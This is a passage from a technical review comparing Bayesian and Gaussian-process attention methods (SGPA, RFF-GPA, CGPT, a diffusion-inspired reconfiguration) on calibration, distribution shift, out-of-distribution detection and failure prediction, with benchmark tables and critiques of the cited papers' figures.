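| RFF-GPA | one row per feature | linear |

Mahfoozi and colleagues timed the training of a single attention layer on random inputs of 64 to 4,096 tokens, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Random-feature attention ran at every length, but SGPA ran out of memory beyond 1,024 tokens and SCGPT's attention layer beyond 512. In the CGPT paper's measurements, SCGPT used less memory than SGPA, but on CIFAR-10 images with only 64 tokens. Mahfoozi and colleagues tested accuracy and calibration on sequences of up to about 512 tokens, so their results for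 longer sequences cover only speed and memory.

### What limits the variance in RFF-GPA

RFF-GPA uses the same tokens as queries and keys, so the $\sigma^2$ limit applies to it in full. The squared entries of each feature vector sum to exactly 1, so the limit for a single token is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ even under the approximation.

The small number of features lowers the average further. $\Phi\Phi^{\top}$ has at most $M$ eigenvalues above zero, and they always add up to $L$. The average variance is highest when these eigenvalues are all equal, which gives

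$$\text{average variance}\le\frac{\sigma^2}{L/M+\sigma^2}\qquad\text{for }L\ge M.$$

At $\sigma^2=1$ and $M=64$, the maximum average variance is 0.20 for 256 tokens, 0.11 for 512 and 0.015 for 4,096, so it falls as the input gets longer, whatever the input contains. Adding features in proportion to the length would prevent this, but computation would again grow with the cube of the length.

The frequencies are a second source of randomness. The model draws new ones for each run from a Gaussian whose mean and variance it learns in training. Mahfoozi and colleagues set the variational distribution equal to the prior and fit the prior itself to the data, an approach called empirical Bayes, whereas variational inference normally keeps the learned distribution close to a fixed prior. The KL term is then zero, so the objective contains only the fit to the training labels. They report that a more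 flexible variational distribution usually collapsed onto the prior and made training less stable.

Without a KL term, the objective does nothing to preserve the noise. The output mean is proportional to the value vectors, but the variance does not depend on them. If training makes the value vectors ten times larger and the output matrix $W_O$ ten times smaller, the layer's mean contribution stays the same, while its noise falls to a tenth. When a sparse Gaussian process is trained with a KL term, that term penalizes large means because they are unlikely under the prior.

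$\sigma^2$ itself is less free to change during training. As $\sigma^2$ approaches zero with tied queries and keys, the exact formula $K(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}V$ approaches $V$, so each token keeps its own value vector and takes nothing from the others. The learned $\sigma^2$ therefore controls how much the tokens mix as well as how noisy they are, and its size cannot be read as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

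### RFF-CGP and the missing part of the variance

RFF-CGP combines random features with CGPT's latent function, which allows separate query and key projections at a cost that still grows linearly with length. Its variance for a query $q$ is

$$\sigma^2\,\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi_O^{\top}\Phi_O+\sigma^2I_M)^{-1}\phi(q),$$

where $\Phi_O$ contains the features of the latent points. A query far from the latent points can have a variance close to 1, so the $\sigma^2$ limit no longer holds.

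This formula is only the first part of CGPT's variance, the uncertainty that would remain if the latent values were known. It leaves out the uncertainty about the latent values and does not contain the keys. Suppose $\sigma^2=0.01$ and a query coincides with its one latent point, but the only key is too far away to provide any information. The full variance is 0.99, since nothing is known about the function at that point, but RFF-CGP's formula gives 0.0099. The formula can therefore give a very small variance for an output even when the keys provide no information about it.

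### The localised-noise test

When Mahfoozi and colleagues added noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a picture of a bird, RFF-GPA's token variance rose mainly around those patches, whether they showed the bird or the background. Each patch covers 2 by 2 pixels. They averaged the variance over four heads and 30 pairs of runs, with and without the noise. Both runs in a pair used the same random frequencies, so redrawing the frequencies could not have caused any difference between them.

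The model still classified the picture as a bird in both cases. The formula for variance within a sequence predicts this rise, because noise makes a patch unlike its neighbours, so they no longer lower its variance.

The result does not show that the variance grows with distance from the training data, because the altered patches probably differed from both the training patches and their neighbours, and either difference could explain the result. Blur would help separate the two explanations because it makes neighbouring patches more alike, so it should lower the variance within a sequence even as the picture becomes harder to recognise. Mahfoozi and colleagues evaluated their models on blurred images, but they averaged accuracy and calibration over all 19 types of corruption and did not report the token variance for each type.

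The variance in this test also does not affect the prediction. The model classifies an image from one extra token, placed in front of the patches, and discards the last layer's patch outputs, so noise on those outputs never reaches the class probabilities. Patch noise in earlier layers can affect the probabilities, because the extra token still attends to the patches in later layers, but the test did not measure that noise.

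### Replacing the layers of a pretrained network

The methods described so far require training a network with a new kind of attention. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* instead starts from a pretrained network and trains a smaller stochastic model to reproduce its intermediate features. The new model replaces the network's layers, which a low-rank adapter would leave in place.

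The method begins by regrouping the network's operations. A standard block applies attention and then a feed-forward network. If the attention output is Gaussian, the feed-forward network distorts it, and the output of the block is no longer Gaussian. The reconfiguration therefore places the boundaries after each attention layer:

$$Z_t=\text{MLP}(\text{LN}(X_t))+X_t,\qquad X_{t-1}=\text{MHSA}(\text{LN}(Z_t))+Z_t.$$

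MLP is the feed-forward network, LN is layer normalisation and MHSA is multi-head self-attention. The index $t$ counts down to 0 at the last layer, and the first step has no feed-forward part. Regrouping makes each step end in attention without changing any computation. With Gaussian process attention, the features after a step are therefore Gaussian, given the features before it.

This sequence resembles a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into data through many small random steps. A diffusion model uses one network for all its steps and gives it the step number as an input. The reconfiguration likewise uses a single Transformer block, the transition model, which takes the current features and the step number and returns a mean and a standard deviation for every feature at the next step.

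The original network stays frozen while the transition model trains on three losses. The first compares its means with the original features, and the second compares its standard deviations with those of the original Gaussian process attention. The third is the classification loss after a random run through all the steps. To classify a new input, the transition model starts from the original embedding, draws new features at each step and passes the final ones to the classification head.

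Because all steps share one set of weights, the new model is smaller than the original, with 2.7 million parameters instead of 6.24 million for a seven-layer image Transformer. It still runs once for every layer it replaces, so it saves more memory than time. The method also scales to larger networks, reducing ViT-B-16, a standard image Transformer, from 86 million parameters to 50 million. For Qwen-2.5, a language model with 494 million parameters, the compute needed for training limited the reconfiguration to the last three blocks. Unfamiliar text can therefore raise the variance only if its features are still distinctive after passing through all the earlier deterministic blocks.

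The argument for a shared transition model is that separate Gaussian processes lose the correlation between layers. In KEP-SVGP, the correlation between first-layer and later-layer features falls quickly, while in the reconfigured model it stays high. This is weak evidence about uncertainty, because layers that add little to their input, with little noise, would keep the correlation high even if their variance were wrong.

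In the reconfigured model, a network computes the variance from the current features without using reference points, so it has the same weakness as attention models that compute their own spread. The transition model can learn to reproduce a useful variance, but only on training inputs. If the original network uses SGPA, most of those inputs lie near the global keys, where the variance is low. The training data then contain few examples of the high variance far from the keys, and the transition model has to extrapolate to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

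There is even less to copy from an ordinary pretrained network, because softmax attention has no trained covariance. The reconfigured versions were still better calibrated than the originals. This improvement may come from training a smaller, noisy model on the same labels. Training a deterministic transition model with the same losses would show how much of the improvement depends on the variance.

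## Results under distribution shift and in out-of-distribution detection

Three papers compare Gaussian process attention with simpler methods on corrupted images, and all three include SGPA. Chen and Li trained image Transformers with five or six attention layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mahfoozi and colleagues used five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, as did *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation*. Because the papers use similar data and network sizes, they also show how well other researchers could reproduce SGPA's results.

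### Calibration on familiar data

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) reported by Chen and Li on test data from the same source as the training data. These results come first because a method that is badly calibrated on familiar inputs is unlikely to be well calibrated on shifted ones. The deterministic model uses kernel attention, as SGPA does. "Augmented" means that training included randomly altered copies of the images.

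| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, augmented | Film reviews | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.208 | 0.041 | 0.406 | 0.107 | 0.052 | 0.264 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.136 | 0.033 | 0.277 | 0.030 | 0.052 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.012 | 0.179 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.211 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.071 | 0.028 | 0.168 | 0.020 | 0.191 | 0.024 |
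| SNGP | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.245 | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.233 |
| Variational inference on the weights | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.202 |
| SGPA | 0.059 | 0.009 | 0.173 | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.208 |

SGPA had a much lower ECE than the deterministic model on all six tasks, and it was never more than 0.3 percentage points less accurate. Without augmentation, variational inference on the weights had the lowest ECE on both CIFAR datasets, but it was less accurate than the deterministic model by six points on CIFAR-10 and 11 points on CIFAR-100. With augmentation, the accuracy gap grew to about 15 points on each dataset, and its ECE on CIFAR-10 was no better than the deterministic model's. Monte Carlo dropout came close to SGPA on most tasks and beat it on augmented CIFAR-100.

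Augmentation helped more than any change to the attention layers. On CIFAR-100, where the network was the same with and without augmentation, augmentation cut the deterministic model's ECE from 0.406 to 0.107. SGPA without augmentation had an ECE of 0.173.

The temperature scaling results look wrong. A single temperature fitted on 5,000 held-out examples should close most of an average gap between confidence and accuracy, as it did in Guo and colleagues' experiments, yet a gap of 13.6 points remained on CIFAR-10. On the film reviews, temperature scaling left the ECE and negative log-likelihood unchanged to four decimal places, so the fitted temperature must have been almost exactly 1, even though the model had a five-point gap. This looks like a problem with the fitting rather than a limit of the method, which makes SGPA's lead over temperature scaling hard to trust.

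Mahfoozi and colleagues found smaller differences. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.065 for the deterministic model, 0.062 after temperature scaling, 0.046 for RFF-GPA (their attention with random Fourier features) and 0.025 for SGPA. RFF-GPA was the most accurate, at 75.9% compared with 71.5% for the deterministic model.

RFF-GPA's advantage was less clear on text. On single-sentence sentiment classification, its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.107 for Monte Carlo dropout, a difference well within the variation between runs. On classifying newsgroup posts by topic, temperature scaling had the best NLL, 1.224 compared with 1.316 for RFF-GPA.

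### Corrupted images

Mahfoozi and colleagues then tested the same CIFAR-10 models, without further training, on CIFAR-10-C, using the usual 15 types of corruption and four additional ones. The table compares results on clean images with results at the highest of the five severity levels, averaged over all corruption types and five training runs.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted |
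|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.715 | 0.503 | 0.065 | 0.209 | 1.718 |
| SNGP | 0.727 | 0.508 | 0.063 | 0.207 | 1.747 |
| SGPA | 0.665 | 0.441 | 0.025 | 0.161 | 1.770 |
| RFF-CGP | 0.737 | 0.490 | 0.066 | 0.197 | 1.714 |
| RFF-GPA | 0.759 | 0.514 | 0.046 | 0.160 | 1.613 |

RFF-GPA and SGPA have almost the same ECE on the corrupted images, but SGPA is seven points less accurate and has the worst NLL in the table. RFF-GPA is the only method here that improves on the deterministic model by a clear margin in all five columns.

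These figures also give a rough idea of how far confidence fell. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the deterministic model's mean confidence dropped 7 points, from 0.78 to 0.71, while its accuracy dropped 21. RFF-GPA's confidence dropped 13 points and its accuracy 25. Confidence therefore fell about half as much as accuracy for RFF-GPA, and about a third as much for the deterministic model.

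It isn't clear that RFF-GPA's variance produced this improvement. RFF-GPA computes the variance by comparing each patch with the other patches in the same image, not with the training data. The model was also already more accurate on clean images, which suggests that it had learned better features. Running the trained model with its noise switched off would separate the two effects, but Mahfoozi and colleagues report no such test.

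Chen and Li compared more methods on corrupted images, and on CIFAR-100-C as well. These are their results at the highest severity.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, ECE | CIFAR-10-C, NLL | CIFAR-10-C augmented, ECE | CIFAR-100-C, ECE | CIFAR-100-C, NLL | CIFAR-100-C augmented, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.436 | 4.50 | 0.209 | 0.621 | 10.56 | 0.280 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.283 | 3.11 | 0.155 | 0.401 | 8.25 | 0.198 |
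| Last-layer Laplace | 0.267 | 2.15 | 0.163 | 0.143 | 3.89 | 0.176 |
| SNGP | 0.272 | 2.53 | 0.137 | 0.406 | 6.50 | 0.143 |
| Variational inference on the weights | 0.168 | 1.70 | 0.153 | 0.258 | 4.90 | 0.082 |
| SGPA | 0.256 | 2.38 | 0.142 | 0.396 | 7.63 | 0.212 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.217 | 2.64 | 0.134 | 0.328 | 6.98 | 0.144 |
| Ensemble of SGPA models | 0.174 | 1.93 | 0.120 | 0.261 | 6.08 | 0.131 |

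Without augmentation, SGPA was far better than the deterministic model, but its probabilities were still poor. Its NLL was 2.38 with ten classes and 7.63 with a hundred. Giving every class the same probability yields better NLLs, 2.30 and 4.61, even though SGPA classified 48% and 23% of the images correctly.

Variational inference on the weights does surprisingly well under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10-C, its NLL was better than SGPA's at every severity except the mildest. At the highest severity, its NLL was much lower and it was only half a point less accurate. On CIFAR-100-C, it was still five points less accurate. Chen and Li set it aside because it underfits, which is a fair objection on clean images.

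The Laplace approximation's ECE on CIFAR-100-C fell as the corruption got worse, from 0.175 at the lowest severity to 0.143 at the highest. This would be expected from a model that is underconfident to begin with, because its accuracy falls towards its confidence. The lower ECE is not a sign that the model recognises corrupted images.

Data augmentation changes how the methods rank. On CIFAR-100-C, SGPA trained with augmentation had a higher ECE than dropout, Laplace and SNGP trained the same way. The deterministic model trained with augmentation had an ECE of 0.280, lower than the 0.396 for SGPA without augmentation. Chen and Li's main comparison also leaves out ordinary softmax attention, which complicates the accuracy results. With augmentation, a deterministic softmax model classified 65% of the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57% for SGPA, although the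 softmax model's ECE was twice as high.

The CGPT paper tested its two models, CGPT and the sparse SCGPT, on the same 19 types of corruption. The table shows averages over all of them.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric kernel attention, deterministic | 0.599 | 0.292 | 2.59 |
| Asymmetric kernel attention, deterministic | 0.603 | 0.304 | 2.88 |
| SGPA | 0.597 | 0.487 | 2.63 |
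| CGPT | 0.586 | 0.192 | 1.52 |
| SCGPT | 0.617 | 0.249 | 1.79 |

CGPT was the best calibrated but slightly less accurate than the deterministic models. It lost accuracy on particular types of corruption. It was two points more accurate than asymmetric kernel attention on noisy images but five points less accurate on blurred ones. SCGPT's scores for noise, blur, weather and digital corruption are 57.7%, 59.6%, 63.3% and 62.5%. These average 60.8%, not the reported 61.7%, so its lead in accuracy is smaller than reported.

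Neither model samples its attention outputs, so only the extra training penalty can explain the better calibration. CGPT became more accurate and better calibrated when the penalty's weight was fixed at 0.7 instead of rising during training. A comparison with other regularisers, or with temperature scaling, would show whether the Gaussian process contributes anything specific.

None of the three papers tests temperature scaling on corrupted images. Chen and Li leave it out because it is meant to calibrate a model on familiar data. That describes the method fairly, but it is a weak reason to omit the competitor that takes the least compute, and earlier results are mixed. Samplawski and colleagues found temperature scaling competitive with Bayesian adapters on noisy medical images, while Hekler and colleagues found that it could worsen calibration under severe corruption.

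KEP-SVGP uses two Gaussian processes for each output dimension. Chen and colleagues also tested it on in-distribution, shifted and out-of-distribution data, and they report good results on all three without a loss of accuracy.

### Sentences from other sources

To study distribution shift in text, Chen and Li trained a network with two attention layers on 7,262 sentences from CoLA, a sentence-acceptability task, and tested it on 516 sentences from other publications. The table reports accuracy as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

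| Method | MCC, familiar sources | MCC, other sources | ECE, other sources | NLL, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, softmax attention | 0.250 | 0.195 | 0.291 | 2.06 |
| Deterministic, kernel attention | 0.261 | 0.186 | 0.291 | 2.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.264 | 0.205 | 0.237 | 1.01 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.260 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.63 |
| SNGP | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.254 | 1.31 |
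| SGPA | 0.272 | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.95 |

SGPA improved on the deterministic kernel model in every column, and its probabilities were less overconfident. But only the Laplace approximation had an NLL below 0.69, the value for a model that gives both answers a probability of one half. SGPA's NLL was 0.91 even on familiar sources, so a user would still have done better to ignore its probabilities and use only its predicted answers.

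The differences in MCC are also small for a test set of this size. A correlation coefficient calculated from 516 sentences has a standard error of about 0.04, which is roughly the gap between SGPA and the deterministic kernel model. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because both models were tested on the same sentences, over five runs.

In the CGPT paper, CGPT had a higher MCC than SGPA on the other sources (0.270 vs. 0.225), a lower ECE (0.230 vs. 0.271) and a lower NLL (0.75 vs. 0.88). Oddly, CGPT's MCC was slightly higher on these unfamiliar sources than on the familiar ones (0.265). SCGPT, the sparse approximation, kept most of CGPT's accuracy on this task, with an MCC of 0.254, but lost its calibration, with an NLL of 2.24, about as bad as that of Chen and Li's deterministic models.

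### Out-of-distribution detection

Chen and Li tested OOD detection on six pairs of image datasets, using predictive entropy as the score. They ranked eight methods on each pair and averaged the ranks. The table also gives the mean AUROC over the six pairs.

| Method | Average rank | Mean AUROC | Average rank, augmented | Mean AUROC, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, kernel attention | 6.17 | 0.695 | 6.17 | 0.780 |
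| Variational inference on the weights | 7.00 | 0.680 | 8.00 | 0.722 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.67 | 0.690 | 4.17 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 5.33 | 0.699 | 6.33 | 0.778 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 4.33 | 0.710 | 4.33 | 0.799 |
| SGPA | 4.50 | 0.705 | 4.00 | 0.800 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.67 | 0.754 | 1.83 | 0.828 |
| Ensemble of SGPA models | 1.33 | 0.746 | 1.17 | 0.832 |

The ranks make SGPA's advantage look larger than it is. Without augmentation, SGPA ranked 1.67 places above the deterministic model on average, but its mean AUROC was only 0.010 higher. The deep ensemble, which consists of deterministic models, gained 0.059 over the single deterministic model. The last-layer Laplace approximation, which leaves every attention layer unchanged, did slightly better than SGPA.

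SGPA's small average gain combines improvements on some dataset pairs with losses on others. It beat the deterministic model at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 (0.750 vs. 0.721) and from mini-ImageNet (0.750 vs. 0.733). It did worse when the out-of-distribution images were house numbers (0.720 vs. 0.748 for the CIFAR-10 models and 0.645 vs. 0.673 for the CIFAR-100 models). House numbers look the least like CIFAR photographs, so a variance that grows with distance from the training data should have helped most there.

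Augmentation raised the deterministic model's mean AUROC by 0.086. Part of this gain may come from the larger network that Chen and Li used for augmented CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where the network stayed the same, the gain was 0.078, more than five times the gain from SGPA without augmentation. With augmentation, SGPA's lead over the deterministic model grew to 0.020, but Laplace and Monte Carlo dropout came within 0.003 of SGPA, making the three methods practically equal.

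The ranking again omits softmax attention, which most people would use, and whether SGPA improves on it depends on the dataset. For the augmented CIFAR-10 models, a deterministic softmax Transformer was better than SGPA at detecting CIFAR-100 images (0.825 compared with 0.801) and mini-ImageNet images (0.838 compared with 0.832), and equally good at detecting house numbers. For the CIFAR-100 models, SGPA was better in all three comparisons, by 0.028 to 0.047.

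Chen and Li also tried a regression task on molecular graphs. They made out-of-distribution graphs by removing the existing connections between atoms and connecting atoms that had not been connected, then used the variance of the prediction as the score. SGPA reached an AUROC of 0.897 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.880, a difference smaller than the error margins. An ensemble of deterministic models reached 0.978. A single deterministic model can't distinguish the altered graphs from the originals this way, because it predicts the same variance for every graph. The type of attention made a large difference. With softmax attention, Monte Carlo dropout scored only 0.457, slightly worse than chance.

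### The choice of score

The CGPT paper separates the effect of the model from the effect of the score. It trains four models on CIFAR-10 and tests them against four other image sets: textures, two versions of a collection of scenes, and cropped images from Tiny ImageNet. For each model it compares four scores. Besides softmax confidence and entropy, these include KL matching, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the typical probabilities for each class, and the energy score:

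$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k).$$

A lower energy indicates a more familiar input. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall size. Logits of (2, 0, 0) and (7, 5, 5) both give a confidence of 0.79, but their energies are −2.24 and −7.24. If a network produces larger logits on familiar images than on others, energy can therefore separate the two groups even when their softmax confidences are the same.

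| Score | Symmetric kernel attention | Asymmetric kernel attention | SGPA | SCGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.686 | 0.692 |
| Entropy | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.692 | 0.699 |
| KL matching | 0.638 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.673 |
| Energy | 0.728 | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.777 |

With softmax confidence, the four models differ by less than 0.01 in AUROC, and the best is deterministic. Switching to energy raised SGPA's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.778 and lowered its false positive rate at 95% true positive rate from 73% to 58%. It also raised the AUROC of asymmetric kernel attention, which is not Bayesian, from 0.695 to 0.762. The energy score can be computed from any classifier's logits in one line of code, so it is a more attractive first step than new attention layers.

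SGPA's most favourable result in this experiment is the 0.016 gap between it and asymmetric kernel attention under the energy score. The table has no error margins, so it's unclear whether the gap would persist in another training run.

The CGPT paper emphasises the mean over all four scores, reporting 0.7027 for SCGPT, 0.7009 for SGPA and 0.7010 for asymmetric kernel attention, but SCGPT's four scores average 0.710. Most of SCGPT's lead comes from KL matching, the weakest of the four scores for every model. Without KL matching, its lead over asymmetric kernel attention is 0.004.

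### SGPA in three papers

The papers' results conflict most clearly on SGPA itself. The table gives averages over all corruption types and severities of CIFAR-10-C for models trained without augmentation. The deterministic model uses kernel attention in the first two papers and softmax attention in the third.

| | Chen and Li | CGPT paper | Mahfoozi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGPA, accuracy | 0.602 | 0.597 | 0.527 |
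| SGPA, ECE | 0.171 | 0.487 | 0.108 |
| SGPA, NLL | 1.59 | 2.63 | 1.42 |
| Deterministic, accuracy | 0.608 | 0.599 | 0.598 |
| Deterministic, ECE | 0.343 | 0.292 | 0.138 |
| Deterministic, NLL | 3.04 | 2.59 | 1.29 |

In Chen and Li's experiments, SGPA halved the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. In the CGPT paper, SGPA increased the error by two thirds. In Mahfoozi and colleagues' version, it lowered the error by about a fifth, but accuracy fell by seven points and NLL got worse.

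SGPA's ECE of 0.487 is probably a mistake or was calculated differently. A model that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate, because its mean confidence can't exceed 1. SGPA's error rate in that experiment was 0.403, so an ECE of 0.487 would require it to be clearly underconfident on some predictions. Yet its accuracy and NLL were almost the same as those of symmetric kernel attention, which had an ECE of 0.292.

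The change in how ECE is defined between versions of Chen and Li's paper doesn't explain the number either, because the earlier definition normally gives a smaller ECE. But their updated tables contain a similar oddity. The softmax model trained on augmented CIFAR-10 has an error rate of 0.110 and an ECE of 0.153, so ordinary attention may have been better calibrated than this result suggests.

CGPT's advantage in calibration disappears if one replaces the doubtful value with Chen and Li's own. On CIFAR-10-C, CGPT had an ECE of 0.192, while SGPA had an ECE of 0.171 and slightly higher accuracy. CGPT keeps a small lead in NLL, 1.52 compared with 1.59.

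Several differences may explain why Mahfoozi and colleagues reached only 66.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with Chen and Li's 77.9%. Mahfoozi and colleagues used patches of 2 by 2 pixels instead of 4 by 4, and classified from a separate token instead of averaging over the patches. They also used 16 global keys instead of 32, but Chen and Li lost no accuracy when they made that change. Initialisation seems more likely to matter, since Chen and Li started SGPA from a partly trained deterministic model, while Mahfoozi and colleagues used one training protocol for all methods. The shared protocol kept the comparison even but may not have suited SGPA.

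The deterministic models differ even more between the two laboratories than the SGPA models do, and this difference matters more for judging whether Bayesian attention is worthwhile. Mahfoozi and colleagues' deterministic Transformer was better calibrated on corrupted images than Chen and Li's SGPA (ECE 0.138 versus 0.171), with almost the same accuracy. Chen and Li trained for 600 epochs and kept the version with the best validation accuracy, which does not prevent the growing overconfidence that Guo and colleagues observed late in training. Choosing the version with the best validation NLL instead would have been a simple test of how much of SGPA's advantage remains over a better-trained deterministic model.

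### Small networks and pretrained ones

All the models in these comparisons were trained from scratch on at most a few tens of thousands of examples. Chen and Li explain that pretraining SGPA would have required too much computation. They also had no pretrained network to start from, because the available Transformers use softmax attention.

As a result, the scores are low by current standards. SGPA classified 78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, or 85% with augmentation, while the pretrained version of LRFormer, Ye and colleagues' distance-based Transformer, reached 97%. In OOD detection, SGPA's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house-number images was 0.720, or 0.875 with augmentation, compared with 0.913 for a pretrained six-layer LRFormer. The networks and training methods differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank the attention mechanisms, but they do show how much performance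 can improve with better features.

Out-of-distribution detection remains difficult even with pretraining. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best detector used the pretrained DINOv3 and still accepted 64% of out-of-distribution images when it accepted 95% of in-distribution ones. In the CGPT paper, SGPA with the energy score accepted 58%, but the out-of-distribution images there were textures, scenes and cropped pictures, which are much easier to distinguish from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

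A useful experiment would add Gaussian process attention to a strong pretrained network and compare it with the same network using the energy score. SGPA's gains might shrink, as they did relative to dropout when augmentation improved the features. They might also grow, since distances between queries and global keys are more informative when the features separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. The networks tested so far are too small to show which effect is stronger.

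## Failure prediction compared with softmax confidence

When a paper reports that a Bayesian model predicts its errors better, the comparison may be between models or between scores. A comparison between models tests the Bayesian model's highest class probability, averaged over its samples, against the softmax confidence of a deterministic model. A comparison between scores uses a single Bayesian model and tests mutual information, or the variance of the sampled probabilities, against that same averaged confidence. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also treats the choice of score as largely independent of the method that produced the predictions.

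A Bayesian model can predict failures better than a standard model because its training gave it better features, or because averaging its predictions lowered its confidence on inputs it gets wrong. Neither advantage requires a separate uncertainty score, so mutual information is worth computing for this task only if it finds errors that the averaged confidence misses.

### What disagreement between samples could add

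Suppose the right answer to a question depends on which earlier noun a pronoun attends to. A deterministic model may assign a wrong answer a confidence of 0.95. If six of ten draws from a Bayesian model assign that answer a probability of 0.95 and the other four assign it 0.05, the averaged confidence is 0.59, and the error moves from the top of the confidence ranking to near the bottom.

The counterargument is that many errors involve ambiguous but familiar inputs, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. A deterministic model already gives such a digit a confidence of about 0.5, which sampling does not need to correct.

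Softmax confidence is low for many errors, but a model can be fairly confident in many others, which a better method could detect. Chen and colleagues trained a deterministic image Transformer on CIFAR-10 as part of their experiments with KEP-SVGP (2024), a method that puts two Gaussian processes on each dimension of the attention output. The deterministic model's softmax confidence ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.86, but a threshold that accepted 95% of its correct answers also accepted 67% of its wrong ones.

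Sampling can't find all highly confident errors. Traub and colleagues found that many of them came from ambiguous or mislabelled images. If the label is wrong, every sample may correctly predict the object in the picture and still be counted as an error. Samples can also all make the same wrong prediction because they rely on the same misleading pattern in the training data.

For the comparison between scores, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, give a theoretical answer. They prove that the best score for rejecting predictions is the total uncertainty that matches the task's loss. If the task simply counts errors, that score is one minus the averaged confidence. The reason is short. Under sample $s$, the predicted class $k$ is wrong with probability $1-p_k^{(s)}$, and averaging over the samples gives

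$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(1-p_k^{(s)}\big)=1-\bar p_k.$$

Disagreement between samples has therefore already lowered the averaged confidence by the right amount. Mutual information also removes the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, although ambiguity causes errors too. Suppose two samples both give (0.5, 0.5) for one input, but give (0.99, 0.01) and (0.7, 0.3) for another. The averaged probabilities imply an error rate of 50% on the first input and about 15% on the second. Their mutual information is 0 and 0.10, so ranking by mutual information treats the first prediction as more reliable, although it is more likely to be wrong.

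The proof assumes that the averaged probabilities are correct. In practice they are often too high, so mutual information can still help predict failures if, among inputs with the same averaged confidence, those with more disagreement are wrong more often. Someone may also want to limit regret, the error in excess of what the best possible predictor would make. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) considers a system that limits both regret and the error rate, for which the optimal score is a weighted mixture of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties.

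*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) points out that all its measures of total uncertainty rank inputs identically when there are only two classes. On such tasks, predictive entropy therefore cannot predict failures better than averaged confidence.

### Confidence and mutual information in the same network

Jaeger and colleagues tested this in 2022 in the FD-Shifts benchmark. They ran Monte Carlo dropout with 50 samples on small convolutional networks and on an image Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better. CAMELYON contains medical images, and iWildCam contains wildlife camera photographs. Within each network, all scores come from the same samples, so differences in AURC reflect only how the scores rank the predictions.

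| Test set | Convolutional: averaged confidence | Convolutional: mean entropy of samples | Convolutional: mutual information | Transformer: averaged confidence | Transformer: mean entropy of samples | Transformer: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 5.49 | 5.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 81.4 | 80.6 | 88.2 | 18.2 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 13.9 |
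| CAMELYON | 6.93 | 6.94 | 7.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CAMELYON, shifted | 151 | 151 | 164 | 304 | 304 | 316 |
| iWildCam | 52.6 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 113 | 113 | 112 |

Mutual information beat averaged confidence in one of twelve comparisons, by less than one percent. It fell furthest behind the other scores on several of the shifted datasets, where epistemic uncertainty should matter most. The mean entropy of the samples, which is supposed to measure only aleatoric uncertainty, did better there. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that their experiments could not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They tested only dropout, so a better posterior over the attention layers might still make disagreement between samples more informative.

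In the benchmark, no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. Either the deterministic model's confidence or dropout's averaged confidence was best or nearly best on every test set without new classes. Which was better depended on the network. On corrupted CIFAR-10, dropout lowered the convolutional network's AURC from 93.0 to 81.4 but raised the Transformer's from 9.8 to 18.2. AURC also depends on accuracy, so these changes don't come only from how well confidence ranks the predictions.

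Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding error that makes softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values extremely close to 1. Once the top logit leads by about 17, the confidence rounds to exactly 1, so leads of 18 and 25 become a tie. On CIFAR-10, 82% of the Transformer's predictions were rounded this way. Its AUROC for ranking errors was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. A Bayesian model's average over ten varied samples is less likely to round to exactly 1, so it could appear to rank errors much better because it has fewer ties. Calculating the softmax in 64-bit precision, or dividing the logits by a temperature first, removes the problem.

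### Dropout in text classifiers

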